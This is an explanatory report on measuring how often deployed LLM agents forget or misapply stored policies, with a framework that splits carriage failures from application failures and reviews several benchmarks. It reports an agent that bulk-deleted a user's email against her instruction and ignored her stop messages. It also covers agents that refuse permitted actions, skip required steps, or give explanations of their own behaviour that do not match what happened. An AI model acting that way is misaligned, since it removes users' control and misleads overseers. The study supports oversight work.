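# Measuring how often deployed LLM agents forget or misapply stored policies

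## How an agent stores a policy and how it can fail to follow it

A language model agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as sending an email, editing a file or changing a record, then reads the result and picks the next action. A stored policy is a standing rule, such as asking before a deletion or keeping documents inside the company, that someone has put in a file, a memory or an earlier message to govern the agent's later actions. Agents sometimes act against their stored policies, and the people responsible for them want to know how often. Counting these violations is difficult partly because the same violation can happen either because the rule was missing from the text the model worked from or because the model acted against a rule that was there.

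### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a widely reported failure in posts that Willison (2026) reproduced. She had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a Mac mini, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces older parts of a session with a shorter summary. "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction," she wrote. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Her screenshot shows it running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, while between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". She finally stopped it by killing the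 processes on the computer.

Almost all of this account comes from Yue's statements and screenshots. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, says in *Incident 1542* (2026) that the agent "reportedly" tried to delete the emails, and it attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* raised the possibility that none of it was real, since she never sent "stop" by itself, which apparently aborts a run. Reports also differ on how many emails were affected. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt* says over 200 were deleted or archived, while IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* refers to thousands.

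The compaction explanation is plausible, but it is an inference, because none of these accounts reproduces the summary that the model received. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reprints Yue's reply to someone who suspected that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She said she had deleted every such line she could find but might have missed one: "that's the part I haven't figured out yet". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she added this inbox, so it may have applied a permission from those accounts to the new one. Compaction also does little to explain why the agent carried on after stop messages that were only minutes old. The software may have queued them during a run, or the model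 may have had them in its context.

### Where a rule lives

A model retains nothing of a session from one call to the next. For each call, the software around it, called the harness, builds an input text, sends it to the model and runs whatever tool call comes back. The text must fit in the context window, which Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* defines as the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that a model can read per request. The system prompt, the tool definitions, any prompt files and the full message history all count toward this limit. The history includes every tool result, so an agent that reads a long inbox fills its window with mail.

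A policy can be stored in several places. The system prompt holds instructions that the operator places at the start of the input. A rule file is a text file that the harness loads when a session starts, such as CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code or AGENTS.md for several other coding agents. A memory store keeps notes from one session to the next, many of them written by the agent itself. In Claude Code, people write CLAUDE.md by hand and the model keeps what it has learned in MEMORY.md, according to one user's notes, *Two Kinds of Remembering*. A rule may also remain in an ordinary chat message, as Yue's did. The location matters because, as *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports, some frameworks preserve system messages through compaction but don't protect rules in memory or conversation.

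Stored text reaches the model by loading or by retrieval. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture*, documentation that postdates the Yue incident, describes both. Two curated files load at the start of each session, up to a size limit. The agent can also search its notes, and the harness adds up to three curated entries per turn when their trigger phrases closely match the incoming message. Daily notes never enter the input automatically. Compaction removes text from the input. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the harness summarises older turns and keeps recent messages intact. The full history stays on disk, so a rule can still be stored verbatim after it has dropped out of the model's input.

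Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Ghost in the Context*, gives the name decision state to the text that the model receives just before it acts, and writes the whole arrangement as

a = M(E(H)),

where H is the raw history, E the harness's procedure for assembling the input, M the model and a the resulting action. The decision state is E(H). A rule can get lost or damaged in E, or it can pass through E unharmed and have no effect in M.

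### One rule in five steps

Chen's running example is an office assistant with the rule "never email outside the company". When asked to forward a contract draft to an outside lawyer, the agent refuses and routes the message internally. After a few thousand more tokens of work, the harness compacts the history into a summary that omits the rule. When the agent gets the same request again, it sends the draft to the lawyer. Five things have to go right for the agent to keep following the rule.

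1. Someone stores the rule. This fails if the rule stays in a passing chat message, or if the store later loses it. OpenClaw, for instance, runs a background process that rewrites its main memory file, merging duplicates and retiring old entries. The software accepts a rewrite that loses no more than a bounded fraction of the existing entries, so one rule could disappear within the tolerance.

2. The harness loads or retrieves it. OpenClaw saves unwritten context to a daily note before compaction, yet the agent must then search for that note. If it does not search, or searches for "contract" when the note is about "external recipients", the rule stays on disk.

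3. The rule is present in the decision state when the agent acts. Loading a rule at the start of a session does not guarantee this two hundred steps later. Compaction or plain truncation can remove the rule in between, or alter it.

4. The model applies the rule. It has to work out that the lawyer's address lies outside the company and that forwarding a draft counts as emailing, and then let the rule decide. It can go wrong at any of these points.

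5. The action shows the result. Here the danger is to the observer. An email to a mailing list called "deal-team" looks internal even if the list includes the lawyer. In the other direction, a guard may block a forbidden email after the model has proposed it, and the outbox then contains no trace of the attempt. Santos-Grueiro counts proposed and executed violations separately for this reason.

A break at step 3 does not always lead to a violation at step 5. An agent that has lost the rule may have no reason to write to anyone outside, or may hold back for some other reason. Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 runs with neutral requests, even where the policy was absent or damaged. In Chen's tests, where the agent was asked to do the forbidden act, compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 30%.

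### When the rule does not arrive intact

A carriage failure occurs when a policy applies but the decision state lacks it, contains a weakened version of it, or attaches it to the wrong object. People loosely call this forgetting, a term that refers to the model's internal workings. Carriage failures can be measured without examining those workings, because anyone who has saved the input can check whether a sentence was in it. Santos-Grueiro distinguishes three kinds.

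Eviction means that the rule is no longer in the agent's input. For example, a user tells a repository agent not to delete release artifacts (the packaged files of a software release) unless a certain verification succeeds. Review comments, logs and planning notes then accumulate, and the instruction has dropped out of the input by the time someone asks the agent to finish the cleanup.

In semantic weakening, the agent retains something that resembles the rule but permits more than the original did. A summary might turn the same instruction into "cleanup artifacts when appropriate", which allows deletion without any verification. Santos-Grueiro's criterion here is soundness, which means that the version in the decision state must not permit an action that the source policy forbids. A check for the exact original sentence would wrongly count harmless rewording as a failure.

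In misbinding, a policy's wording stays the same but what it refers to changes. Suppose a user says of a contract, "do not send this draft outside the company", and then moves on to a press release in the same session. If the summary lists the instruction under the press release, the agent may withhold the press release and send out the contract. Santos-Grueiro found less experimental evidence for misbinding than for eviction or weakening.

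A summary can also make a rule stricter. If "never email outside the company" becomes "never send email", an agent that declines to write to a colleague is following the text it received. The agent does nothing forbidden, so Santos-Grueiro records this as a loss of usefulness, separate from weakening. A single count of carriage failures that included both would combine leaks with delays.

### When the rule is in view

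An application failure occurs when the decision state contains the policy correctly but the agent still breaks or misapplies it. In the simplest case, the agent ignores the policy. OpenClaw designed its file of user preferences around this problem, citing the PrefEval benchmark. After a few turns in that benchmark, models stopped applying a preference that was merely present in the context, but restating it near the request helped.

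Some evidence suggests that such lapses need not come from missing information. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents move through grid worlds rendered as text, and used the models' reports and internal activations to estimate what information about the situation was available to them. That information was often more reliable than the agents' behaviour. The grid worlds did not include office rules such as email policies, so the result applies to those only by analogy.

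An agent can also misapply a rule. For example, it has "never email outside the company" in its context, but mistakes the law firm's address for a company one because the domain names look similar, and sends the draft. The agent took the rule into account but was wrong about the address.

When an agent follows an outdated version of a policy, the type of failure depends on which versions were in the decision state. Suppose the company once allowed email to its auditors and later withdrew the exception. If both versions are in the decision state and the agent follows the old one, that is an application failure. OpenClaw's documentation warns of this risk when a preference history only grows, and recommends overwriting the old entry. If only the old version reached the model, the current policy was missing, so it is a carriage failure.

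The last form of failure is needless refusal, in which the agent has the correct rule but refuses to do something the rule allows, such as emailing a colleague in another office. A count of forbidden actions misses these refusals, so an agent that refused every request would get a perfect score.

### Why the action and the apology do not settle it

Suppose a log shows that the agent sent the outside lawyer one email with the contract draft attached. The table lists six hypothetical decision states that could have preceded it.

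| What the decision state held about outside email | What the email amounts to |
|---|---|
| Nothing, although the rule is in a file on disk | Carriage failure: eviction, or retrieval that never happened |
| "Prefer internal recipients where possible" | Carriage failure: semantic weakening |
| "Do not send the draft outside", placed under a press release | Carriage failure: misbinding |
| An expired version that exempts outside lawyers | Carriage failure: the current rule is missing |
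| "Never email outside the company" | Application failure |
| The rule, and a later message from its owner exempting this lawyer | No violation |

The email is the same in every row, but the failures need very different repairs. Better wording or a stronger model won't help if the harness dropped the rule, and protecting the rule from compaction won't help if the agent had it in view and sent the email anyway. Even when the rule is missing from the decision state, its absence may not have caused the failure, because the agent might have sent the email with the rule present. Testing this requires a rerun with the rule restored.

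When Yue asked the agent about her instruction, it replied, "I violated it," according to IBTimes UK. TechRadar's article, by an employee of the software company Kore.ai, reports that the agent said it remembered the instruction, but also states as fact that it "had simply forgotten" it. Both could be true, because the agent answered from a later decision state than the one it had acted on. By then the input may have included Yue's complaint, which mentioned the missing approval, or text that the agent had looked up in the saved history. The agent's claim to remember the instruction is therefore weak evidence of what the input contained when the deletions began.

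More generally, a model's explanation of its own behaviour may not reflect the actual causes. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares such explanations with confabulation, in which patients with certain brain lesions sincerely give false reasons for what they did. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported in 1977 that healthy people do something similar when asked why they preferred one item to another. On this view, a model asked to explain itself produces probable text without access to the causes of its behaviour. This is an argument by analogy, but *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reviews experiments in which the reasoning that models wrote out while working on a problem frequently diverged from the computation behind the answer. In one of these studies, however, models depended more on their written reasoning when the problem was computationally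 heavier or when their training had targeted reasoning.

The reasoning an agent writes before it acts is therefore still useful, mostly as evidence about carriage. If the agent quotes the email rule word for word just before sending the email, the rule was very probably in the decision state. If it never mentions the rule, only the saved input can show whether the rule was absent or was present and ignored.

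## Choosing the rate to estimate

Estimating how often an agent breaks its rules requires first defining five things: the population of deployments, the period, the set of policies, the unit of count, and what counts as a violation. Two teams could read the same log correctly and report rates twenty times apart because they chose different definitions.

### Which sessions, which months, which rules

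The population is the set of sessions that the rate describes, such as all those of one company's office assistant. Which sessions it includes matters because compliance can change within a session. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) audited a deployed career-advice agent against its own system prompt, using all 17,930 turns of its conversations with 185 trial participants. One version of the prompt capped replies at two sentences. Overall, 72% of replies fit the cap, but the share fell from 82% early in a session to 62% past the fifteenth turn. A service with longer conversations would probably see an overall rate below 72%, even with the same model and prompt.

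The period matters because the harness can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints to three separate changes, all resolved by 20 April 2026. Each affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Willison (2026) singled out one change, in which Anthropic meant to clear the model's older reasoning once from sessions idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive". The complaints were about general quality, not broken policies, but a similar fault could also affect rule following. A rate pooled over the first half of 2026 would mix sessions with and without the faults.

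The measured rate depends on which policies are tested, because models break some rules far more often than others. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models eight formatting rules in a scripted debugging session. Three required certain text in every response and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. At turn 25, in the runs without extra tool descriptions, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the bullet-point ban in only 20% of trials, but it averaged 82% across all eight rules, partly because it met the three requirements every time. Models also need to be told some rules more than others. In Chen's tests, compaction raised violations of organisation-specific policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of hard safety norms, which models tend to respect anyway, by only 6. Adding a few such norms to the policy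 set would lower the average violation rate without making the agent more reliable on the company's own rules.

### What counts as a violation

An agent can propose a forbidden action that never takes effect. In Claude Code's auto mode, for instance, a classifier checks each tool call, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do knowledge engineering, logs rejected requests but counts only "committed" violations, meaning forbidden changes that took effect. Santos-Grueiro counts proposed violations as well.

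The executed rate measures the agent and its guard together, while the proposed rate measures the agent alone. If an agent proposes 50 forbidden emails and the guard stops 45, the organisation has five leaks. Anyone considering removing the guard, or giving the agent a tool the guard does not cover, needs to know that the agent proposed 50.

Proposals also need a counting rule, because a blocked agent may try again. Five attempts to send the same email could count as five violations or one. *PROBE* (2026), a paper on auditing tool-using agents, reports both a raw count and a count that includes each violated policy once per episode. When the raw count is much larger, repeated violations of one or two policies may account for most of it.

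Unnecessary refusals require a separate rate, with the occasions when the rule allowed the action as the denominator. Santos-Grueiro reports unnecessary refusals, malformed outputs and runs with no action as separate outcomes, so that these runs stay in the denominator.

This rate also depends on whether it is measured per run or per call. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested a guard model on 114 recorded runs, each with about 15 tool calls, and found that it wrongly blocked at least one call in 66.67% of the compliant runs. If false alarms were independent across calls, a rate of about 7% per call would produce the same figure.

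### Four rates from one log

Suppose an office assistant has the rule "never email outside the company". Its log for one month contains 1,000 sessions with 10,000 turns in total, where a turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. The rule applied in 400 of the sessions, which contained 500 opportunities, or occasions when the agent could have broken the rule. The agent sent 30 forbidden emails across 16 sessions, never more than one in a turn.

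| Denominator | Calculation | Rate | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 30 / 10,000 | 0.3% | How many violations to plan for at a given volume of traffic |
| Sessions | 16 / 1,000 | 1.6% | How many sessions will need someone to follow up |
| Sessions in which the rule applied | 16 / 400 | 4% | Whether to give the agent tasks that involve outside parties |
| Opportunities | 30 / 500 | 6% | Whether to trust the model with the rule or add a hard block |

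The rate per turn depends on both how often the rule applies and how often the agent breaks it when it applies. If opportunities doubled next month while the number of turns stayed the same, an equally reliable agent's violation rate would rise from 0.3% to 0.6% per turn but stay at 6% per opportunity. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) divides violations by all time steps and warns that a rarely applicable rule then scores high "almost automatically". The paper still uses this measure because the two driving systems it compares face the same scenarios, so each rule applies about equally often to both. A rate per turn could likewise compare two versions of an office agent if both received the same requests.

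When traffic differs, the rate per opportunity is the better comparison. For this reason, *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, divides by the number of events that trigger a safety rule. *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) likewise excludes conditional rules that a coding agent's run never triggered.

Converting a rate per opportunity into a rate per session requires knowing how violations cluster. In the invented log, 16 sessions contain all 30 violations, an average of almost two each. Ding and colleagues scored Claude Opus 4.5 at 85.64% when they averaged over individual checks, but it passed every check in only 28.11% of tasks. Tasks had about 33 checks on average, so if failures had been independent, it would have passed every check in fewer than 1% of tasks. The failures must therefore have been concentrated in some tasks. Clustering also widens the confidence interval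 around a rate per opportunity.

Sometimes the unit is clear from the rule. Nepal and colleagues could check the scripted ending once per session (it appeared in 98% of sessions) and the length cap once per reply. But the prompt also told the agent to ask "gently challenging" questions, without saying how often. The agent challenged participants in 1.2% of its turns, and 45% of participants received at least one challenge over the whole programme. Neither figure is a violation rate, because calculating one requires deciding when a challenge was due.

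### Splitting the rate by whether the rule was present

The rate per opportunity can be split according to whether the rule reached the decision state:

P(violation) = P(absent) × P(violation if absent) + P(present) × P(violation if present)

Here "present" means the decision state held the rule correctly. A weakened or misbound rule counts as absent, so the first term covers all carriage failures and the second covers application failures. Every probability is a share of opportunities. The share of sessions in which compaction dropped the rule can't be used as P(absent), because compaction may have dropped it after the last request it applied to.

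Suppose that the rule is absent at 2% of opportunities, and that the agent commits a violation at 40% of those and at 1% of the rest. Then

P(violation) = 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0080 + 0.0098 = 0.0178.

The total violation rate is 1.78%, of which 0.8 percentage points occur with the rule absent. Losing the rule makes a violation forty times as likely in this example, but more than half of the violations happen with the rule in view because almost all the opportunities do. The inputs are invented, but a large contrast is realistic, since Chen found violation rates of 38% where compaction had dropped the rule and 0% where it had survived. Counting violations would also miss the carriage failures at 1.2% of opportunities, where the rule is missing but the agent does nothing wrong.

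Keeping the rule in context every time would not remove the whole 0.8 points, because an agent sometimes breaks a rule even when it is in context. If restoring the rule cut the violation rate in those cases to 1%, 0.02 points would remain, a reduction of 0.78. The rate may be higher than that, because rules tend to go missing in long, crowded sessions, where the model may also be worse at applying a rule that is present. At a rate of 10%, 0.2 points would remain, a reduction of 0.6. Finding out which figure is closer would require rerunning those cases with the rule restored.

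### Counting the occasions when nothing happened

All of these calculations need the number of opportunities, and most opportunities are not recorded. If the agent breaks the rule by emailing the lawyer, the message is in the outbox, but if it follows the rule, the log may not show that the rule applied.

This affects prohibitions most. An agent that obeys a requirement, such as putting an incident number in every reply, produces evidence each time. At turn 13 of Gamage's test, Mistral Large 3 included the required number in all of its responses but broke the bullet-point ban in 63% of them. A monitor that looked only for the required text would have missed those violations. For some rules about process, both compliance and violation are hard to detect. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to read each file individually, where the output text doesn't show whether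 the agent complied. A log of tool calls might show it.

The denominator therefore has to come from records of the situations the agent faced. Railways have the same problem with red signals, since a driver can pass one only after approaching it. *Signals Passed at Danger*, from Britain's rail safety body RSSB, reports that passenger trains pass the most red signals per year but have the lowest rate per red signal approached. There are many passenger trains, but they usually get priority, so freight trains approach 2.3 times as many red signals per mile.

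Estimates of how often trains approach red signals used to come from driver surveys, which *A method for classifying red signal approaches using train operational data* describes as having significant shortcomings. Its analysis of 94 million approaches found that 5% of trains stopped at a red. RSSB now offers the rail industry a tool that counts red approaches by combining data on signal status and train movements.

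For an agent, the equivalent is to search the requests and tool results for every point where the agent could realistically have taken the forbidden action. It is difficult to decide how widely to search. Santos-Grueiro treats a policy as applicable, before the agent acts, if it could govern any action available for the request. That test is sensible for deciding which rules to load, but using it for the denominator could count every turn with an email tool as an opportunity. Counting only the emails the agent sent would give too few opportunities, because it omits the times when the agent was asked to write to an outsider and declined. A workable definition would count an occasion when the request, or the material in front of the agent, gave it a reason to write to an outsider.

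Reviewers should settle that definition before looking at the violations. Violations are easier to find than silent compliance, so a careless search inflates the violation rate. If reviewers of the invented log found all 30 violations but only 300 of the 500 opportunities, they would report 10% instead of 6%.

Hospital researchers have conventions for similar problems. Studies of drug errors usually divide the number of errors by all the doses given plus all the doses omitted, as in the *Observational study on medication administration errors at a University Hospital in Brazil*, so an omitted dose still counts as an opportunity for error. The review *Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients* counted 52 publications that used this denominator and 14 that used observed doses instead. The median rate of wrong-dose errors was 1.4% in the first group and 3.2% in the second, but the two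 groups studied different hospitals, so the denominator may not explain the whole gap.

Hand-washing audits have a rule against double counting. *Health Care Workers' Adherence to Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Emergency Surgical Room* gives the example of a doctor who changes a dressing, removes gloves and leaves the room, and so has three reasons to wash but only one opportunity. Similarly, a request to email three attachments to the lawyer in one message is one opportunity. Different rules still need separate counts, because an agent that can send email but cannot delete files has no opportunities under a deletion rule. *How to get over with medication errors underestimation?* criticises the standard dose count for a similar reason, since not every drug is exposed to every type of error.

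### Weighting by severity

A count of thirty forbidden emails is the same whether they were thank-you notes or contract drafts. Weighting violations by severity could separate the two cases, but someone has to choose the weights. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) weights each rule according to the regulation or policy it comes from. The notes and the contracts would still score the same under that method, since both break the email rule.

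An evaluator can instead weight each event individually. For *Medication Errors in Vietnamese Hospitals*, a doctor, a nurse and two pharmacists scored the potential outcome of each wrong dose from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death). The study used the mean score to classify errors as minor, moderate or severe, and also calculated the unweighted error rate.

A weighted figure helps in deciding what to repair first, and *PROBE* recommends using one for this, but on its own it can hide how often the agent fails. Suppose two agents each have 500 opportunities, and one wrongly sends 30 thank-you notes while the other wrongly sends three contracts. If a note has a weight of 1 and a contract has a weight of 10, both agents score 30, although their raw rates are 6% and 0.6%. The second agent would look twice as safe as the first if a contract had a weight of 5, and twice as dangerous if it had a weight of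 20.

Reporting the raw rate and the counts at each severity level lets readers apply their own weights. *SOCpilot* (2026), which checks language models' plans for responding to security incidents, takes this approach, recording the share of runs with any violation, the number of violations per run and the counts by severity.

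## Tests of rule following when the rule is in view

Opportunities to apply a policy are easier to count in a controlled test than in a log, because the tester writes the policy, puts it in the agent's input and stages the occasions on which it applies. If the policy stays in the input until the agent acts, any violation is an application failure. Such tests should therefore estimate P(violation if present), but published scores often measure something else, such as whether the agent finished a customer's task.

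### Customer service agents with a written policy

Tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, is a widely used test of this kind, in which an agent serves customers under a company policy. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes its airline domain. The agent's system prompt contains a policy several pages long. A second language model, GPT 4.1 by default, plays a customer who wants, for example, to book a flight. Some of the agent's tools only read records, and six change them, including one that makes a booking and one that cancels it. Before booking, the agent must verify the customer's identity with a lookup, offer travel insurance, record the answer and get explicit confirmation. When the conversation ends, the scorer compares the airline's database with the state it should be in and checks a set of plain-language assertions about the run. The trial succeeds only if both checks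 pass.

Of the 50 airline tasks, 26 require the agent to change something. The other 24 require it to refuse, because the customer wants something the policy forbids.

An agent may handle a request correctly once and fail on the next attempt. The benchmark therefore reports pass^k, the chance that all k repeated trials of a task succeed. If each trial succeeds with probability 0.9 and the trials are independent, then

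pass^8 = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43,

so an agent that is right 90% of the time gets through eight trials without a failure only 43% of the time. When a tester has run n trials of a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k trials that contain no failure, C(c, k) / C(n, k). A task with three successes in four trials scores 0.75 for k = 1, 0.5 for k = 2 and 0 for k = 4. The benchmark score is the average over tasks.

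Some tasks are much harder than others, so multiplying the average success rate by itself gives the wrong value for pass^4. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT 5.4 four times on every task with no guard. The last column below shows what pass^4 would have been if all tasks in a domain had been equally hard and the trials independent.

| Domain | Tasks | pass^1 | pass^4 | (pass^1)^4 |
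|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 46.0% | 16.8% |
| Retail | 114 | 80.0% | 59.6% | 41.0% |
| Telecom | 114 | 38.4% | 19.3% | 2.2% |

Measured pass^4 is well above the last column in every domain, so failures are concentrated in particular tasks. An operator who assumed that failures were independent would be too pessimistic about the requests this agent handles well and might overlook a smaller group that it mishandles almost every time.

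On the airline tasks, Kang and colleagues measured a pass^4 of 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46% for GPT 5.4. These 2026 results are the latest available for frontier models, but newer models are already in use. Studies of coding agents from October and November 2026 used Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which may well score higher.

Agents often fail tasks without breaking a rule. In single airline trials, GPT 5.4 succeeded on 86.5% of the tasks that required a refusal but only 43.3% of those that required a change. Failing a refusal task mostly means that the agent made a change the policy forbids, so the 13.5% failure rate approximates the violation rate. The equivalent failure rate in telecom was 27.9%. An agent that fails a task requiring a change may have skipped a required step, but it may also have refused for no reason or booked the wrong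 flight. The overall failure rate of 36% includes all of these errors, so it does not measure violations alone.

A successful task can also contain a violation. If an agent books without insurance and never asks about it, but the customer would have declined anyway, the final database is the same as if the agent had asked. This matters because most of the policy requirements are procedural: 67.4% for airline, 98.0% for telecom and nearly all for retail, as classified by Kang and colleagues. The database comparison cannot detect a skipped step that leaves the data unchanged, though the assertions may catch some skipped steps.

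The policy was in the agent's prompt throughout these trials, and some evidence suggests that the model could have recognised its violations. Before each change to the database, Kang and colleagues had a second copy of the same model check the conversation against the policy and a checklist, and block the change if a requirement was missing. With this checker, all three models refused correctly in all four trials of all 24 refusal tasks, and GPT 5.4's overall pass^4 rose from 46% to 58%. When the researchers removed the checklist and hid the dialogue from the checker, it let no changes through in the 104 trials that required one, because a customer's consent appears only in the dialogue.

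Rewriting the policy more explicitly did not have the same effect. Kang and colleagues turned each policy into a graph of steps and put the graph in GPT 5.4's prompt. Pass^4 rose from 46% to 48% on airline tasks and fell from 57.5% to 35% on a 40-task retail set. When a separate model used the same graph to track progress and told the agent which step came next, pass^4 was 62% on airline and 72.5% on retail. The agent apparently had more trouble keeping its place in the procedure than it did from not having the procedure in view.

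### Scoring the path as well as the outcome

JourneyBench directly tests whether an agent follows a procedure. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) built it from 703 simulated conversations in e-commerce, loan applications and telecommunications. Each domain has a graph of tasks, and each conversation follows one path through it. A loan application, for example, goes through identity verification, credit evaluation, financial assessment and risk assessment before the decision. If an agent skipped the risk assessment and approved the loan, a check of the approval alone would pass it.

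The benchmark compares the agent's tool calls with the expected sequence. Any missing, extra or misordered call gives the conversation a score of 0. If the sequence matches, the score is the share of parameter values that the agent filled in correctly. The average over all conversations is the User Journey Coverage Score.

GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the whole procedure in its system prompt. It scored 0.871 when the customer supplied everything and the tools worked, but 0.511 when a tool failed and 0.309 when the customer could not supply a required detail. Balaji and colleagues read low-scoring conversations and found that agents with the full procedure in the prompt often carried on despite a missing input or a failed call, a problem that a test with only cooperative customers would mostly have missed.

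They also tried a controller that showed the agent one task at a time and used the tool results to choose the next one. GPT-4o's score rose to 0.717, almost entirely because it handled disruptions better. In ordinary conversations it scored 0.873, almost the same as before. GPT-4o-mini with the controller scored 0.649, higher than GPT-4o without it. These models are old by late-2026 standards, so the comparison between conditions is more useful than the absolute scores.

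The strict sequence has its own drawbacks. An agent that looks up a customer's record twice scores 0, the same as one that never assesses risk. An agent also loses points, without having broken the procedure, if it takes every step but enters a credit score of 700, copied from an example in the tool's description, instead of the customer's 720. Failures of the simulated customer can lower the score too. Because the score counts only tool calls, it would not reflect a failure to ask for consent. Subtracting the score from 1 therefore doesn't give a violation rate either. To measure one, an evaluator could keep JourneyBench's recorded paths and count only the omissions and reorderings that the policy forbids.

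### Prohibitions in long conversations

A rule can lose effect as the conversation grows, even while it remains in the input. Gamage tested this in April 2026 with 4,416 trials on 12 models from eight providers. In each trial, the agent used simulated tools to investigate a connection timeout in a web application. At turn 2, the user told it to read a policy file containing the eight formatting rules and acknowledge them. The investigation continued to turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asked for a detailed report on the incident. A script then checked the report against every rule. Most combinations of model, depth and condition had 30 trials. The longest conversations reached about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so the rules were still in view.

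Gamage reports as the main result that Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with requirements held at 100%. But the prohibition figures cover only the ban on bullet points, and the 100% figure covers only the requirement to include an incident number. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% at turn 5 to 53% at turn 25. Its compliance with the bans on headers, the first person and the word "however" never dropped below 87%.

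Gamage reports rule-by-rule results for only four of the 12 models. The table gives compliance at turns 5 and 25 for one prohibition and two requirements, in the trials without extra tool descriptions.

| Model | No bullet points | Include the incident number | End with the audit tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
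| Nemotron Super 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage reports that prohibitions failed significantly more often than requirements in Mistral, Qwen and Nemotron, three of the four models with suitable data. Eight models remain untested. The paper's published figures seem to support the pattern in fewer than three models. Nemotron broke requirements more often than prohibitions (17% against 11%) when averaged over all the rules, depths and tool conditions, and so did Qwen (23% against 17%). Qwen shows the pattern if one compares only the bullet-point ban with the incident number, but it also frequently omitted the audit tag, which is another requirement. Only Mistral shows the pattern overall, and two of the five prohibitions account for most of it.

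For the other eight models, the data show only whether a report broke at least one rule. Without added tools, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's reports that did so rose from 3% at turn 5 to 47% at turn 25. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every trial at every depth, so this measure could not show its rule following getting worse.

Long conversations contain more text as well as more turns, and Gamage tried to separate their effects. One set of trials added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 cloud tools that the task did not need. This raised the share of reports with a broken rule by 12.7 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.3 in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage also tested those two models with neutral descriptions of 20 monitoring tools, which were roughly as long. Gamage attributes 62% of the increase in Gemini and all of it in Llama to the content of the cloud descriptions rather than their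 length. But neither model is among the four with rule-by-rule results, and Mistral had no padding trials, so these controls cannot explain Mistral's decline.

Gamage suspects that a model attends less to a policy as more text separates it from the current turn, but the study could not test this because the commercial interfaces do not expose attention weights. Gamage also considers another possible explanation, that models imitate their own earlier replies. A reply with the incident number gives the next one an example to follow, whereas a reply without bullet points gives no such visible example. Once one reply contains bullet points, later replies may copy them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. If imitation is the cause, an agent's first violation matters much more than the length of its session.

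The paper recommends restating prohibitions before a "safe turn depth", the turn at which compliance with a rule falls below 50%. For Mistral and the bullet-point ban, with the extra tools present, that was turn 10.6. A 50% compliance rate is a very low standard for a rule that matters, and the remedy is untested because none of the three experimental conditions restated the rules. The study also does not show that a rule such as "never reveal API keys" would decay in the same way. Gamage chose formatting rules because safety training does not reinforce them and a script can check them. Chen's results for hard safety norms suggest that models may follow security rules more reliably.

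### Rule files in coding agents

Application failures are easy to count in the code that coding agents write. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, most with a CLAUDE.md file that told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the agent wrote 1,669 functions and never added the comment, so any comment in the other sessions was a response to the rule. With the file, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in about 60% to 68% of functions on the main codebase, depending on the file's layout. The rule is so simple that misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the failures.

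McMillan detected no difference in compliance from varying the instruction file's length between 25 and 500 lines, moving the rule from the top to the bottom, spreading the instructions over several files, or adding a second file that forbade comments inside functions. For position and the number of files, the study could not exclude effects smaller than about 6 percentage points. Compliance varied far more with the coding task. It was 84% when the agent built a button and 45% when it reorganised an existing sidebar, so a team that measured only one of those tasks would badly misjudge compliance on the other.

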